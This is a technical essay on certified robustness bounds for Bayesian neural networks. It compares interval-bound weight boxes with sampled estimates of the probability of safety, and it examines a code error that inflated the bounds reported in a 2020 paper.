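These results are impossible with the printed settings. The boxes may have been wider than stated, fewer weights may have been random, or the calculation may have overestimated the masses. Batten and colleagues did find that the code for the 2020 paper overestimates the masses, because it pools the ranges of several boxes separately for each weight before multiplying. That error alone would not explain the later figures, because with five boxes it would typically give about 0.1 for a collision-avoidance network, far below 0.98.

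### What overlapping boxes add

Wider boxes bring the required number down to something practical, but then the boxes start to overlap. Two boxes of the same size are disjoint only if their centres differ by more than 2λσ in at least one weight. Otherwise their ranges meet in every weight, and the boxes share a region. For one weight, two sampled centres are within 2λσ of each other with probability erf(λ), so

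probability that two sampled boxes overlap = erf(λ)ⁿ

The table below compares the boxes' average masses and their chances of being disjoint for the MNIST network. The third column gives the smallest number of boxes whose average masses add up to at least 0.5, assuming every box is safe and overlaps don't reduce the total.

| λ | Average mass of a sampled box | Boxes needed for 0.5, at least | Chance that two boxes are disjoint |
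|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁵²⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁵²³ | 0.89 |
| 4 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ | 9 × 10²⁰⁶ | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 14,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | 0.11 | 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7 | 0.93 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Boxes with λ = 3 are usually disjoint, so their probability masses can be added, but each mass is close to zero. Boxes large enough to hold a useful amount of probability overlap almost every other box.

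Overlaps can be small, however. At λ = 6, two sampled boxes hold about 0.11 each and share only about 0.011 on average. Adding boxes therefore still helps, and ten boxes cover about 0.67 of the posterior on average if all of them are safe. The algorithm may not be able to count all of this, because Wicker and colleagues keep the bound valid by subtracting every pairwise overlap, which subtracts too much where three or more boxes overlap. With ten boxes, the corrected total averages about 0.54, and adding an eleventh lowers it. Including the overlaps among three or more boxes would recover the missing probability, but it would require calculating many more terms.

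At λ = 7, the first box holds 0.93 of the posterior on average, and a second adds only about 0.07.

Batten and colleagues describe the same tendency in an appendix on the limitations of their methods. They write that as the number of dimensions rises, sampling large boxes becomes more important and sampling multiple boxes becomes less effective. By the formulas, a single sampled box needs a λ of about 6.36 to hold half of the MNIST network's posterior on average. With 10,500 boxes, λ must still be about 5.5, so thousands of additional checks allow the boxes to be only 13% narrower. A single box centered on the posterior mean takes one check and holds half of the posterior at λ = 4.50, which makes it 29% narrower than the single sampled box.

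## Why one box size cannot suit every input

A wider box holds more mass, but it also contains more extreme networks, so the verifier (the bound propagation step) is more likely to reject it. Wicker and colleagues mention this trade-off when they introduce λ. The width at which a box fails depends on the image, so although a single centred box with λ = 6 holds enough mass for the MNIST network, it may not pass the verifier for every image.

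### The worst corner of a box

A linear model shows how much a wide box demands. Let s be the score of the predicted label minus the score of its closest rival, so that a network is safe if s ≥ 0, and suppose that

s = m + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + gₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is the deviation of weight i from its mean, in standard deviations, and gᵢ is the change in s per standard deviation. The margin m is the value of s when every weight is at its mean. For now, the image is fixed and only the weights vary.

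If there are 10,000 weights, each with gᵢ = 0.01, the variances add up to 10,000 · 0.0001 = 1, so s is a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation 1. With a margin of 3, a network is unsafe only if s falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so P_safe is 0.9987.

In a centred box with half-width λ, the worst network is the corner where every weight is λ standard deviations from its mean in the harmful direction. That lowers s by 10,000 · 0.01 · λ = 100λ. The box is safe only if 100λ is at most 3, so the widest safe box has λ = 0.03. Each weight falls in that range with probability 0.024, and all 10,000 do so with probability about 10⁻¹⁶²¹⁰. This is the best lower bound a centred box can give on the probability of safety, even though almost every network in this posterior is safe.

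When n is 10,000, a box that holds half the posterior needs λ = 3.98, so the margin would have to be 398. At that margin, a draw would be unsafe only if its score fell 398 standard deviations below the mean.

The gap comes from two different ways of adding up the same influences:

shift at the worst corner: λ · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

standard deviation over draws: √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

Let gᵢ be the change in score when weight i moves by one standard deviation. If every gᵢ equals g, the score at the box's worst corner is λ·n·g from the mean and the score's standard deviation is √n·g, so the corner is λ√n standard deviations from the mean. In a random draw, harmful and harmless deviations mostly cancel, while at the corner they are all harmful. With 10,000 weights, the chance that a draw has only harmful deviations is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. A box with λ = 4 contains about half the posterior,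 and only about 0.13% of that mass is unsafe, but the algorithm has to discard the whole box because the corner is unsafe.

The factor is largest, at √n, when all the weights have equal influence, and it shrinks if a few weights have most of the influence. In the MNIST network √n is 319, but most pixels of a digit are black, and a weight attached to a black pixel has no effect on the output for that image. The weights of a hidden unit whose output is zero also have no effect.

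The influence of the weight from pixel j to hidden unit k is proportional to the pixel's brightness times the unit's effect on s, so the factor for the hidden-layer weights is the product of a pixel part and a unit part. For a typical digit, the brightnesses add up to about 100 and the square root of their summed squares is about 9.4, so the pixel part is their ratio, about 10.7. If 64 units are active and their effects resemble Gaussian draws, the unit part is about 0.8 · √64 = 6.4. The factor is therefore roughly 68, and a box with λ = 4.5 would need a margin of about 300 output standard deviations.

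### When the box has the wrong shape

In the linear model each weight appears only once, so IBP is exact and the bound is loose only because a box has to fit inside the safe set. That set lies on one side of a flat boundary that is diagonal to all 10,000 axes, so a box inside it can touch the boundary only at a corner.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) faced the same limitation in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* when they looked for safe weights for BNNs that control a system indefinitely. Their safe sets are also boxes around the means. They consider this natural for a distribution with a single peak, but call it "a somewhat restrictive shape" and suggest studying more general ones.

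The benefit of improving the box's proportions depends on how influence is distributed among the weights. Suppose one weight has g = 1 and the other 9,999 have no influence. The output standard deviation is still 1, and P_safe is still 0.9987 for a margin of 3. If the box uses one λ for all weights, the one influential weight limits it to λ = 3, and its posterior mass is 2 × 10⁻¹². If the other weights could vary without limit, the box would hold 0.9973 of the posterior.

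When 10,000 weights have equal influence, changing the box's proportions does not solve the problem. Of all axis-aligned boxes inside the safe set, the one with the most mass leaves every weight free in the harmless direction and lets it move by up to 0.03 standard deviations in the harmful one. Each weight then stays in range with probability 0.512, so the box's mass is about 10⁻²⁹⁰⁸.

### When bound propagation overestimates the output

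In a network with several layers, the verifier may also reject a safe box because its bounds on the output are too wide. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how much IBP overestimates the output range when the weights are fixed and only the input varies. They define tightness as the width of the exact output range divided by the width of IBP's range, so 1 means IBP's range is exact and values near 0 mean it is too wide to be useful.

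For networks without activation functions, the tightness of IBP (the width of the true output range divided by the width of IBP's range) can be derived exactly. The true range depends on the product of all the weight matrices, where positive and negative paths from a pixel to an output can cancel. IBP takes absolute values layer by layer, which prevents this cancellation. With two layers of random Gaussian weights and d hidden units, the ratio of the expected widths is close to √(π/(2d)), so IBP's range is about nine times too wide for 128 hidden units and 18 times too wide for 512. With ReLUs the tightness is about 1.4 times higher, but it falls in the same way as hidden units are added.

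Adding depth is worse, because tightness shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. With four layers and at least 128 units in each hidden layer, the range IBP computes is at least 80 times too wide on average. These figures are for random weights, before training.

Training can make the ranges much tighter or leave them extremely loose. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With training on adversarial examples, the tightness was 0.001 and the accuracy 81.2%. Training on IBP bounds instead raised the tightness to 0.803 but lowered the accuracy to 63.0%.

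A BNN verifier must also propagate the image region, so its bounds are loose in the same way, and the weight ranges add more looseness at every layer. If the output range is ten times too wide, the verifier can certify a box that is safe up to λ = 45 only up to roughly λ = 4.5. Batten and colleagues note that their methods are vulnerable to loose verification because they rely on single large boxes, and that a tighter verifier would help.

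In 2023, Wicker and colleagues had a similar experience with a BNN that distinguishes two kinds of traffic sign. Without robust training it reached 98% accuracy, but they could not certify a single image they tested. With robust training the accuracy dropped to 72%, and they certified a correct averaged prediction for 53.8% of 250 images. (As in their other 2023 experiments, the printed box size is too small for such results if all 471,000 parameters are random, so the contrast is more informative than the percentage.)

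On MNIST, the gap between the largest ε certified as safe and the smallest certified as unsafe grew as the network got wider or deeper. The paper attributes this to both looser bound propagation and the larger number of weights, but the experiment does not separate the two.

### The widest box the verifier accepts

Let λ*(x) be the half-width of the widest box, centred on the posterior mean, that the verifier accepts for image x. If the verifier cannot prove the mean network safe, λ*(x) is zero. The best bound for the image from one centred box is erf(λ*(x)/√2)ⁿ.

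If all weights have the same σ and the output is roughly linear in the pixels and weights, then for a perfect verifier

λ*(x) ≈ (m − ε·A) / (σ·B)

where m is the margin for this image, A is the sum over all pixels of the absolute change in s per unit of brightness, and B is the same sum over all weights, per unit of weight. The numerator is the margin left after the worst change to the image. The denominator is how much of it each unit of λ uses up.

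The formula explains most of what affects λ*(x). A seven that resembles a one has a smaller margin than a clear seven, and therefore a smaller λ*(x). A larger ε uses up more of the margin. Steep gradients reduce λ*(x) by increasing both A and B. A broader posterior increases σ. Depth matters mainly because a real verifier overestimates the output range, which makes λ*(x) smaller than the formula predicts.

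Suppose that the margin is 5, A is 80, B is 1,000 and σ is 0.001. Then λ*(x) is 5 − 80ε, and the best centred box in the MNIST network gives the following bounds:

| ε | λ*(x) | Best bound from one centred box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 0.00625 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.0125 | 4 | 0.0016 |
| 0.025 | 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ |
| 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |

P_safe doesn't follow this collapse. With the earlier factor of 68, the standard deviation of s is about 0.015. At ε = 0.025, the remaining margin of 3 is therefore about 200 standard deviations, and practically every network in the posterior is safe. At ε = 0.0625, the mean network has no margin left, and P_safe does drop.

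In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues observed the effects of gradient and ε in a small regression task in which a network learned the curve y = x³ from noisy data. The certified bounds were highest where the network's output was flat, and they fell as the input region grew. The paper's code inflated the masses, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the reported values.

### Three inputs under three fixed sizes

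Fixed-size sampling sets λ in advance, regardless of the input image. Batten and colleagues identify this as a weakness because one input may allow large boxes around the mean, while another input to the same network allows only small ones.

Take three images, A, B and C, for which λ*(x) is 3, 4.5 and 6. The network has 101,770 weights, and each image gets one centred box.

| Image | Bound with λ = 3 | Bound with λ = 4.5 | Bound with λ = 6 | Bound with λ = λ*(x) |
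|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, λ* = 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ |
| B, λ* = 4.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C, λ* = 6 | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.50 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

With λ = 3, the verifier accepts all three boxes, but the bounds are too small to be useful. With λ = 4.5, B's bound reaches its maximum, but C's is only half its maximum. With λ = 6, C's bound is close to its maximum, but B's drops to zero. The average bound is 0.33 for both λ = 4.5 and λ = 6, so an average over a test set would not distinguish them. A user who needs a P_safe of at least 0.95 would prefer λ = 6, which certifies one image, to λ = 4.5, which certifies none.

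Even at its own optimal box size, λ*(x), image A gets a bound of practically zero, although P_safe may be close to 1. A useful bound for this image requires a tighter verifier, a differently shaped region or a method without boxes.

A fixed size barely lowers the bound for images whose λ*(x) is far from the threshold. An image with λ*(x) = 20 also gets a bound of 0.9998 at λ = 6, and an image with λ*(x) = 2 gets no useful bound at any size. The threshold depends on n and not on the image, so a well-chosen λ can work for all the easy images of a network. A fixed size mainly weakens the bounds for images whose λ*(x) is between about 4.0 and 5.7, where the best bound rises from 0.1% to 99.9%.

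Sampled boxes behave the same way but need to be about 1.41 times as wide. The margin also varies a little from draw to draw, so the verifier may accept a box around one draw and reject an equally wide box around another.

### Why most images score near zero or near one

The range between failure and success is so narrow that few images should fall inside it. Batten and colleagues found that 89.1% of the correctly classified images in their MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 units had a bound either above 99.9% or below 0.1%. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, 68.6% did.

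These figures come from a method that, unlike fixed-size sampling, enlarges each box until the verifier rejects it. The option to stretch boxes according to the gradient was turned off. Each bound therefore comes from boxes close to the widest that the verifier would accept, and most of these still held either almost nothing or almost everything. The samples are small, with 50 images per network, so the percentages probably stand for 41 of 46 images and 24 of 35.

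The network with 256 hidden units has 203,530 weights. The average mass of a box around a sampled centre is 0.1% at λ ≈ 5.9 and 99.9% at λ ≈ 8.3, so the mass goes from almost none to almost all if an image allows a box just 1.41 times as wide. If the widths of the images' widest acceptable boxes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a twentyfold range that included this interval, about 11% of them would fall inside it. The observed share is 10.9%, but nobody has measured the actual spread, so the close match may be luck.

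Batten and colleagues' counts of expansion steps are also consistent with this. The boxes grow by the same amount at each step, and on the MNIST networks the bound became meaningful after 8 steps and reached its maximum after at most 13. Boxes are about 1.6 times as wide after 13 steps as after 8.

The scores may also be extreme because P_safe itself is close to 0 or 1. If all the networks in a posterior are nearly identical, either almost all of them are safe or almost none are, and even a perfect method would give extreme values. The 256-unit network has a very narrow posterior, so this probably contributes. Batten and colleagues gave the convolutional network a broader posterior, and fewer of its images had extreme scores. But the two networks also differ in data, architecture and number of random weights, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each cause contributes.

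Batten and colleagues say that for images at the low end, adversarial examples appear before the bound becomes substantial. But their method stops when the verifier can no longer rule out adversarial examples, not when it finds one, and the verifier can fail to rule them out even when every network in the box is safe.

For images between the extremes, small changes in the box greatly affect the bound. For one CIFAR-10 image, stretching the box according to the gradient raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. Making the box roughly 15% wider while keeping its proportions would have had the same effect.

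### Choosing λ by grid search

Fixed-size sampling requires choosing λ in advance. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues used one value per dataset: 2 for two industrial regression tasks, 2.5 for collision avoidance and MNIST, and 3 for traffic signs. When Batten and colleagues tested the method, they chose λ by grid search, trying a list of values and keeping the best. They report that a poor choice gives trivially small bounds.

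Every certified bound is valid whatever λ produced it, so the user can try ten values on an image and report the largest bound. Picking the highest of ten sampled estimates, by contrast, would bias the answer upwards. The user can also choose a different λ for each image, but searching over ten values takes ten times as many checks per image as using a single fixed value.

A coarse grid can easily miss the useful sizes. For the 256-unit network, sampled boxes contain almost no probability mass at λ = 5. At λ = 10 they contain nearly all of it, but verification fails for every image that only allows boxes up to λ = 8 or 9. A grid of 1, 2, 5 and 10 has no values between 5 and 10.

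A poorly chosen λ may have affected the published comparison. On this network, tuned fixed-size sampling reached an average bound of 22.0%, and expanding the boxes raised it to 50.0%. If the average covers 50 images and only about five of them had intermediate bounds, then at least 20 had bounds above 99.9%. For those 20, the verifier must have accepted boxes with λ of around 8. A fixed λ of 8 should therefore have certified nearly all of them and given an average of about 40%, so using a single box size cannot explain the whole gap.

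### What a narrow posterior makes easy

Posterior spread affects λ*(x) most directly, because λ is the box's size in units of σ. Six of the MNIST networks that Batten and colleagues tested came from Wicker and colleagues' 2020 paper and have posterior standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵. Two others, which Batten and colleagues trained themselves, have standard deviations of about 10⁻³.

In the earlier example, with a margin of 5 and ε = 0, σ = 0.001 gave λ*(x) = 5. Reducing σ alone to 0.00001 raises λ*(x) to 500, so any λ between 6 and 500 gives a bound of practically 1 for the narrower posterior. By this estimate, the box size should hardly matter for the older networks. Expanding the boxes still improved the results for several of them, perhaps because the verifier is much looser than the estimate assumes or because the grid search chose poor sizes.

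Networks with such a narrow posterior are almost deterministic. For a typical digit, a random draw changes the input to a hidden unit by about 0.0001, which rarely affects the prediction. The averages from fixed-size sampling also suggest this. For all six older networks, but not the two broader ones, they are exact multiples of 2%, as they would be if each of 50 images scored either 0 or 1.

A bound of 0.999 on a nearly deterministic BNN is valid and covers every image in the region T, which is as useful as it would be for an ordinary network. But the bound is little more than a certificate for the mean network, which an ordinary verifier could provide without weight boxes, so it is weak evidence that the method can handle real uncertainty about the weights. One could test this by verifying the mean network alone on the same images. If the same images pass, the calculation over weight space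 has added very little.

Broader posteriors are harder to certify with boxes, but they may be more robust in practice. Batten and colleagues attacked all their networks with a gradient-based search that could change each pixel by up to 0.05. A network with a narrow posterior and two hidden layers of 256 units classified 92% of the unaltered images correctly, as did one with a broad posterior and two layers of 150. Under attack, the first classified 16% correctly and the second 54%. The networks differ in size, training and posterior spread, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, an average certified bound is a poor way to rank BNNs with different posterior spreads, because a narrow posterior can raise the bound without making the predictions more robust.

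*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patane and colleagues, 2023) bounds the BNN's averaged prediction by working backwards through the layers instead of adding up weight boxes. It reports certifying robustness even for BNNs with large posterior variance and thousands of neurons.

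## Certified bounds compared with estimates from sampled networks

P_safe is a proportion of networks, so one can estimate it by drawing N networks from the posterior, checking whether each is safe on all of T, and reporting the share that pass.

Sampling checks each network separately, so an unsafe network no longer prevents safe ones nearby from being counted. In the linear model with 10,000 equally influential weights, the best centred box gave a bound of about 10⁻¹⁶²¹⁰, although P_safe was 0.9987. If 500 networks are drawn from the same posterior, there is a 97% chance that at most two are unsafe, which would give an estimate of at least 0.996.

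The estimate can still be wrong, because the sample may by chance contain too large a share of safe networks, and some kinds of check pass unsafe networks.

### How the check affects the estimate

An adversarial attack proves a network unsafe if it finds an image in T that changes the network's prediction. A network may still be unsafe when the attack fails, because the attack may have missed such an image. The share of sampled networks on which the attack fails therefore tends to be higher than P_safe, and a weaker attack gives a higher estimate.

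IBP makes the opposite mistake and rejects some safe networks. This happens less often than with weight boxes, because here only the pixels have ranges and each weight is a single number. Given enough time, a complete verifier avoids both mistakes by either proving a network safe or finding an image that changes its prediction, but on a large network it may never finish.

Attacks and IBP are both fast, so both can be run on the same sample. Suppose an attack breaks 10 of 500 networks and IBP proves 440 safe. The share of safe networks in the sample is then between 0.88 and 0.98, and only the remaining 50 networks need a complete verifier.

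For a BNN with 512 hidden units that tells ones from sevens, Cardelli and colleagues used a method that finds the worst image in the region. It was too slow for whole images, so they let only a small patch of pixels vary. For the full set of digits and for a traffic-sign network with about 4.3 million weights, they used gradient-based attacks instead.

Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared four priors using only attacks. Their BNNs have 16 hidden units and classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements. They attacked each of 100 networks sampled from the posterior with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction that most increases the network's error. (The caption to the results gives 4,000 networks.) They counted an outcome as safe if the attack changed none of the sampled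 networks' predictions, and unsafe if it changed all of them.

With the usual Gaussian prior, 58.3% of outcomes were safe and 14.7% unsafe, compared with 76.1% and 2.9% with one of the new priors. Comparing these percentages is a reasonable way to rank priors if the attack works equally well against all four BNNs. The percentages are weak evidence about P_safe itself, because "safe" only means that a simple attack failed on every sampled network.

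### What N safe networks can show

Suppose that all N sampled networks pass a check that never accepts an unsafe network. If P_safe were p, this would happen with probability pᴺ. The exact 95% lower limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

lower limit = 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 50 the limit is 0.942. A BNN with a lower P_safe than that has less than a 5% chance of passing all 50 checks. One can demand a much smaller chance of error than 5% by replacing 0.05 in the formula:

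| Networks checked, all safe | 95% lower limit | Lower limit with a one-in-a-billion chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.942 | 0.661 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.813 |
| 500 | 0.994 | 0.959 |
| 5,000 | 0.9994 | 0.996 |

The formula does not depend on the number of weights, n, so five hundred safe networks give a limit of 0.994 whether each has a thousand weights or a billion. A larger network takes longer to check, and IBP may reject more of the safe ones, but sampling avoids the problem with fixed-size boxes, which hold exponentially less of the posterior as n grows.

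The computation is usually modest too. Wicker and colleagues processed about 77 boxes per second with IBP in 2020, and at that speed, checking 500 collision-avoidance networks would take about seven seconds.

The lower limit can stay high even if a few networks fail. If 480 of 500 pass, the exact 95% lower limit is 0.942, the same as when 50 of 50 pass. The lower limit is also valid if IBP is the check, because the share of the posterior that passes IBP can't exceed P_safe. If an attack is the check, only an upper limit is valid. In the example with 10 networks broken and 440 proved safe, the 95% lower and upper limits on P_safe are 0.853 and 0.989.

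These limits assume that the draws are independent and that the user chose N in advance. Someone who keeps drawing until the result looks good has a higher chance of error than the stated 5%. Draws from a Gaussian posterior are independent, but successive networks in an HMC chain are correlated, so 500 of them provide less information than 500 independent ones.

The 5% also applies to each image separately, so a user who computes limits for 100 images may get several wrong. Dividing the permitted error among the images fixes this and lowers the limits only slightly. The 2023 collision-avoidance experiment covered about 1.8 million input regions. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, each region may have an error probability of 0.05 divided by 1.8 million. Even then, if all 500 sampled networks are safe for a region, its limit is 0.966, and the same 500 networks can be used for every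 region.

Sampling requires many networks only when failures must be very rare. If 1% of a posterior's networks are unsafe, a sample of 50 will contain no unsafe networks 61% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that P_safe is above 0.999 takes 2,995 networks without a single failure, and showing that it is above 0.999999 takes about three million. A certificate can establish such values with a single check. In the MNIST network with 101,770 weights, a centred box with λ = 6.9 holds more than 0.999999 of the posterior, so if the verifier accepts the box, P_safe is also above 0.999999.

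### Setting the error in advance

Cardelli and colleagues wanted an estimate of known accuracy instead of a lower limit. In their experiments, the estimate had to be within θ = 0.075 of the true probability, with at most a γ = 0.075 chance of a larger error. The Chernoff bound, a standard result on averages of independent trials, gives a sufficient sample size:

N > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²) = 3.283 / 0.01125 = 291.9

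So 292 networks are enough, whatever the true probability is. A smaller sample would do when the probability is close to 0 or 1, because then nearly all the networks give the same result.

A tighter bound that Pascal Massart published in 1990 exploits this, but the sample size it gives depends on the probability one is trying to estimate. Cardelli and colleagues therefore used a sequential scheme, which works as follows:

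1. Draw a network and check it.
2. Compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability from all the checks so far.
3. Take the end of the interval that is nearer to one half, since that is the less favourable case, and compute the sample size that Massart's bound requires there.
4. Stop if the sample has reached that size or the Chernoff size, whichever is smaller. Otherwise draw another network.

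With their settings, the scheme needs at most 171 networks if the interval lies below 0.1 and at most 181 if it lies above 0.9. For probabilities between about 0.23 and 0.79, the Chernoff sample size of 292 is smaller than the scheme's. Using fewer networks saves computation because each one must be verified separately. The estimates took an average of 120 seconds per image.

A guarantee of this kind gives a weaker lower bound than an exact limit computed from the same sample. If all 292 networks pass, the guarantee puts P_safe above 0.925, with a 7.5% chance of error. The exact 95% lower limit is 0.990.

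### What a certificate adds

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues object that statistical methods cannot in practice give the certified guarantees that safety-critical applications need. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues repeat the point and stress that their own bounds hold with probability 1.

The objection is correct, but its practical weight depends on how large the chance of error is, and sampling can make it tiny. In the same 2023 paper, they count an input region as safe if P_safe is above 0.98, so they accept that up to 2% of the posterior may consist of unsafe networks. Checking 1,026 networks without a failure would establish the same threshold with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. It is hard to see why someone who tolerates the first risk should refuse the second. (If P_safe is only slightly above 0.98, some networks will fail, and the sample has to be much larger.)

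A stronger argument for certificates is that they yield an explicit set of safe weights. Checking whether a particular network belongs to the set only requires comparing its weights with the edges of the boxes. One can also restrict the posterior to the boxes, so that every network drawn from it is safe. Wicker and colleagues note that Lechner and colleagues did something similar for control systems, changing the posterior to give probability only to safe weights.

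This works even for a box that holds only 10⁻¹²⁰ of the posterior, because one can draw each weight directly from the part of its Gaussian inside the box. But the restricted distribution is narrower than the original, so the BNN no longer expresses the same uncertainty.

Sampling offers a similar option. If a sound verifier proves 480 of 500 sampled networks safe, one can discard the Gaussian and use those 480 networks as the BNN. P_safe for the new BNN is exactly 1, with no statistical error. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the input region that was checked, so weights that are safe for one image may not be safe for another.

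Neither method tests how good the approximate posterior is, which can matter more than the choice of method. Cardelli and colleagues trained BNNs on the same digits with HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, which creates different networks by switching off random units. The three had similar accuracy, but as the input region grew, the estimated robustness fell gradually for HMC and variational inference and abruptly from 1 to 0 for dropout, as it would for a single fixed network. A valid certificate for the dropout posterior could still describe a distribution with far too little uncertainty.

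### The comparison of 2020 and the error in its code

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues compared their certified bounds with estimates from 500 sampled networks, averaging over 100 MNIST images. For a BNN with two hidden layers of 512 units (about 670,000 weights), they reported a bound within 5% of the estimate. If this is correct, sampled boxes can capture nearly all the safe networks in a very high-dimensional posterior.

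But the bound came from the code in which Batten and colleagues found an error. For each weight, the code merges the ranges from all the safe boxes. It then multiplies the probabilities of the merged ranges over all the weights, instead of adding up the masses of the boxes.

Merging the ranges first includes networks that take some weights from one box and the rest from another. Such a network may lie outside every box, so the verifier may never have checked it.

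Take two boxes. In the first, every weight is between −1 and 0 standard deviations from its mean, and in the second, every weight is between 0 and 1. Each of these ranges has a probability of 0.341, and the merged range from −1 to 1 has twice that. The two calculations give

correct total: 2 · 0.341ⁿ

code: (2 · 0.341)ⁿ = 2ⁿ · 0.341ⁿ

For n weights, the code's result is too large by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹. With two weights, it gives 0.466 instead of 0.233 because it counts a whole square when the boxes fill only two opposite quarters of it. The factor is 512 with ten weights and more than 10³⁰⁶³⁵ with 101,770.

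The inflated figure can also exceed P_safe, which a lower bound must never do. For example, suppose a network multiplies two standard Gaussian weights and is safe if the product isn't negative. The weights have the same sign half the time, so P_safe is 0.5. The box with both weights between −3 and 0 is safe, and so is the box with both between 0 and 3. Their total mass of 0.497 is a valid and very tight lower bound, but the code would return 0.995.

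Sampled boxes have the same problem, because the merged ranges cover more of each weight's distribution as the algorithm keeps more boxes. If the verifier accepted 100 sampled boxes with λ = 2.5 for the MNIST network with 101,770 weights, the code would return about 0.77, even though the boxes have a total mass below 10⁻⁵⁵⁰.

This may explain why the bounds agreed so well with the estimates. The code returns a value near 1 if many boxes pass and 0 if none do. The posteriors in these experiments were so narrow that the sampled estimate for an image would usually be close to 0 or 1 too. The two can therefore have similar averages over 100 images, even though the code's value does not depend on the mass of the boxes.

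The error does not affect the theorem in the 2020 paper or its pseudocode, which computes the mass of each box separately. However, the accompanying text describes merging the boxes "iteratively over each dimension", which is close to what the code does. To check that they had not misread the code, Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning researchers to review that part without hinting that anything was wrong, and both found the same error.

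With the calculation corrected and the box size tuned, fixed-size sampling gives an average bound of 22.0% for the network with two layers of 512 units. Batten and colleagues made new estimates for all nine of their BNNs, drawing 50 networks for each estimate and checking them with IBP. For most of the BNNs, the estimates were still higher than all the certified bounds, including those from Batten and colleagues' own methods.

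Their corrected results cover MNIST but not collision avoidance, for which the 2020 paper reports bounds between 0.970 and 0.9999. If the same code produced those bounds, they are unreliable too. The 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues predates the correction, but its handling of overlapping boxes would avoid the error.

Comparing the bound with a sampled estimate could not have exposed the mistake, because an inflated bound can still be lower than the estimate. Drawing new networks and counting how many lie inside the boxes would have exposed it. If the boxes hold 77% of the posterior, about 77 of 100 new networks should lie inside at least one box, but in the example with λ = 2.5, none would.

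### A comparison from 2026

A more recent comparison comes from federated learning, in which several clients each train a network on their own data and a server combines the networks without seeing the data. In *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*, Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (2026) had two, three or five clients train BNNs on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing, and the server combined the clients' posteriors into one.

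They sampled 200 box centres for each λ from 3 to 7 and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.001. The algorithm kept at most eight boxes per image and rejected any box that overlapped one it had already kept, so it could add up the boxes' masses. For comparison, they drew 300 networks from the combined posterior and recorded the share that IBP accepted.

Averaged by dataset, architecture and way of combining the posteriors, the certified bounds ranged from 72% to 91%, and the sampled estimates were 5.5 to 13.3 percentage points higher. So certified bounds can be fairly close to sampled estimates even for networks with 50,000 to 100,000 weights, at least under these settings.

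Mohammadi and colleagues warn that the sampled figure is neither the exact P_safe nor an upper bound on it, since IBP rejects some safe networks. But it does estimate an upper limit for this kind of certificate. If IBP accepts a box, it must also accept each network inside the box, because narrowing the weight ranges never widens the output ranges. The certified mass therefore can't exceed the share of the posterior that IBP accepts. Both figures depend on the same verifier, so apart from sampling error, the gap between them measures only the probability mass lost by using boxes.

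In one group of MNIST results, this cost is easy to trace. The networks have 128 hidden units, IBP accepted every sampled network, and the certified bound was 92.74% with no variation between training configurations. The average mass of a single sampled box with λ = 7 is

erf(3.5)^101,770 = 0.927

This suggests that the certificate for each image consisted of one box with λ = 7, the largest size on the list, and that the missing 7.3% is the probability outside that box. The limit of eight boxes would have made no difference, because two boxes of this size almost always overlap. One such box per image also fits the lack of variation across images and networks. A box's mass depends only on how many standard deviations its centre is from the mean, so the same random draws always give the same mass.

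The networks with 64 hidden units provide a second check. The formula gives 96.3% for their 50,890 weights. The bound was 95.73% in the group of MNIST results where IBP accepted every sampled network and the bound did not vary. Individual boxes of this size differ in mass by roughly one percentage point, so the agreement is about as close as one could expect, and the closer match for 128 units is partly luck.

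In these groups, the gap comes from the choice of boxes, not from weakness in the networks. For the network with 128 units, a sampled box with λ = 8 would contain about 0.998 of the posterior, and a box with λ = 7 centred on the mean would contain more than 0.999999. The posterior is so narrow that IBP would probably have accepted both. All 300 sampled networks were safe, which gives a 95% lower limit of 0.990 and supports a stronger statement than the certificate does.

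Elsewhere the gap also arises because, on some images, IBP accepts the individual networks but not a box with λ = 7. If the largest box it accepts has λ = 6, the bound for the network with 128 units drops from about 0.93 to 0.11. The largest gap, 13.3 points, occurs for networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on Fashion-MNIST. These have 55,050 weights, so the probability outside a box with λ = 7 accounts for only about four of those points. Most of the rest probably comes from the second layer, which loosens IBP's ranges.

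The study is a poor test of real uncertainty about the weights, because Mohammadi and colleagues replaced the learned standard deviations with a fixed value of 10⁻⁵. They did this to study the effects of combining posteriors in a controlled setting. Averaging the weights of k clients then divides the standard deviation by √k, which narrows the posterior further.

The sampled results also indicate that the networks hardly differed from one another. Almost all the group averages match what one would get if each configuration had 20 test images (the stated number is 50) and all 300 networks passed on some images and none passed on the others. Verifying only the mean network would have given nearly the same figures.

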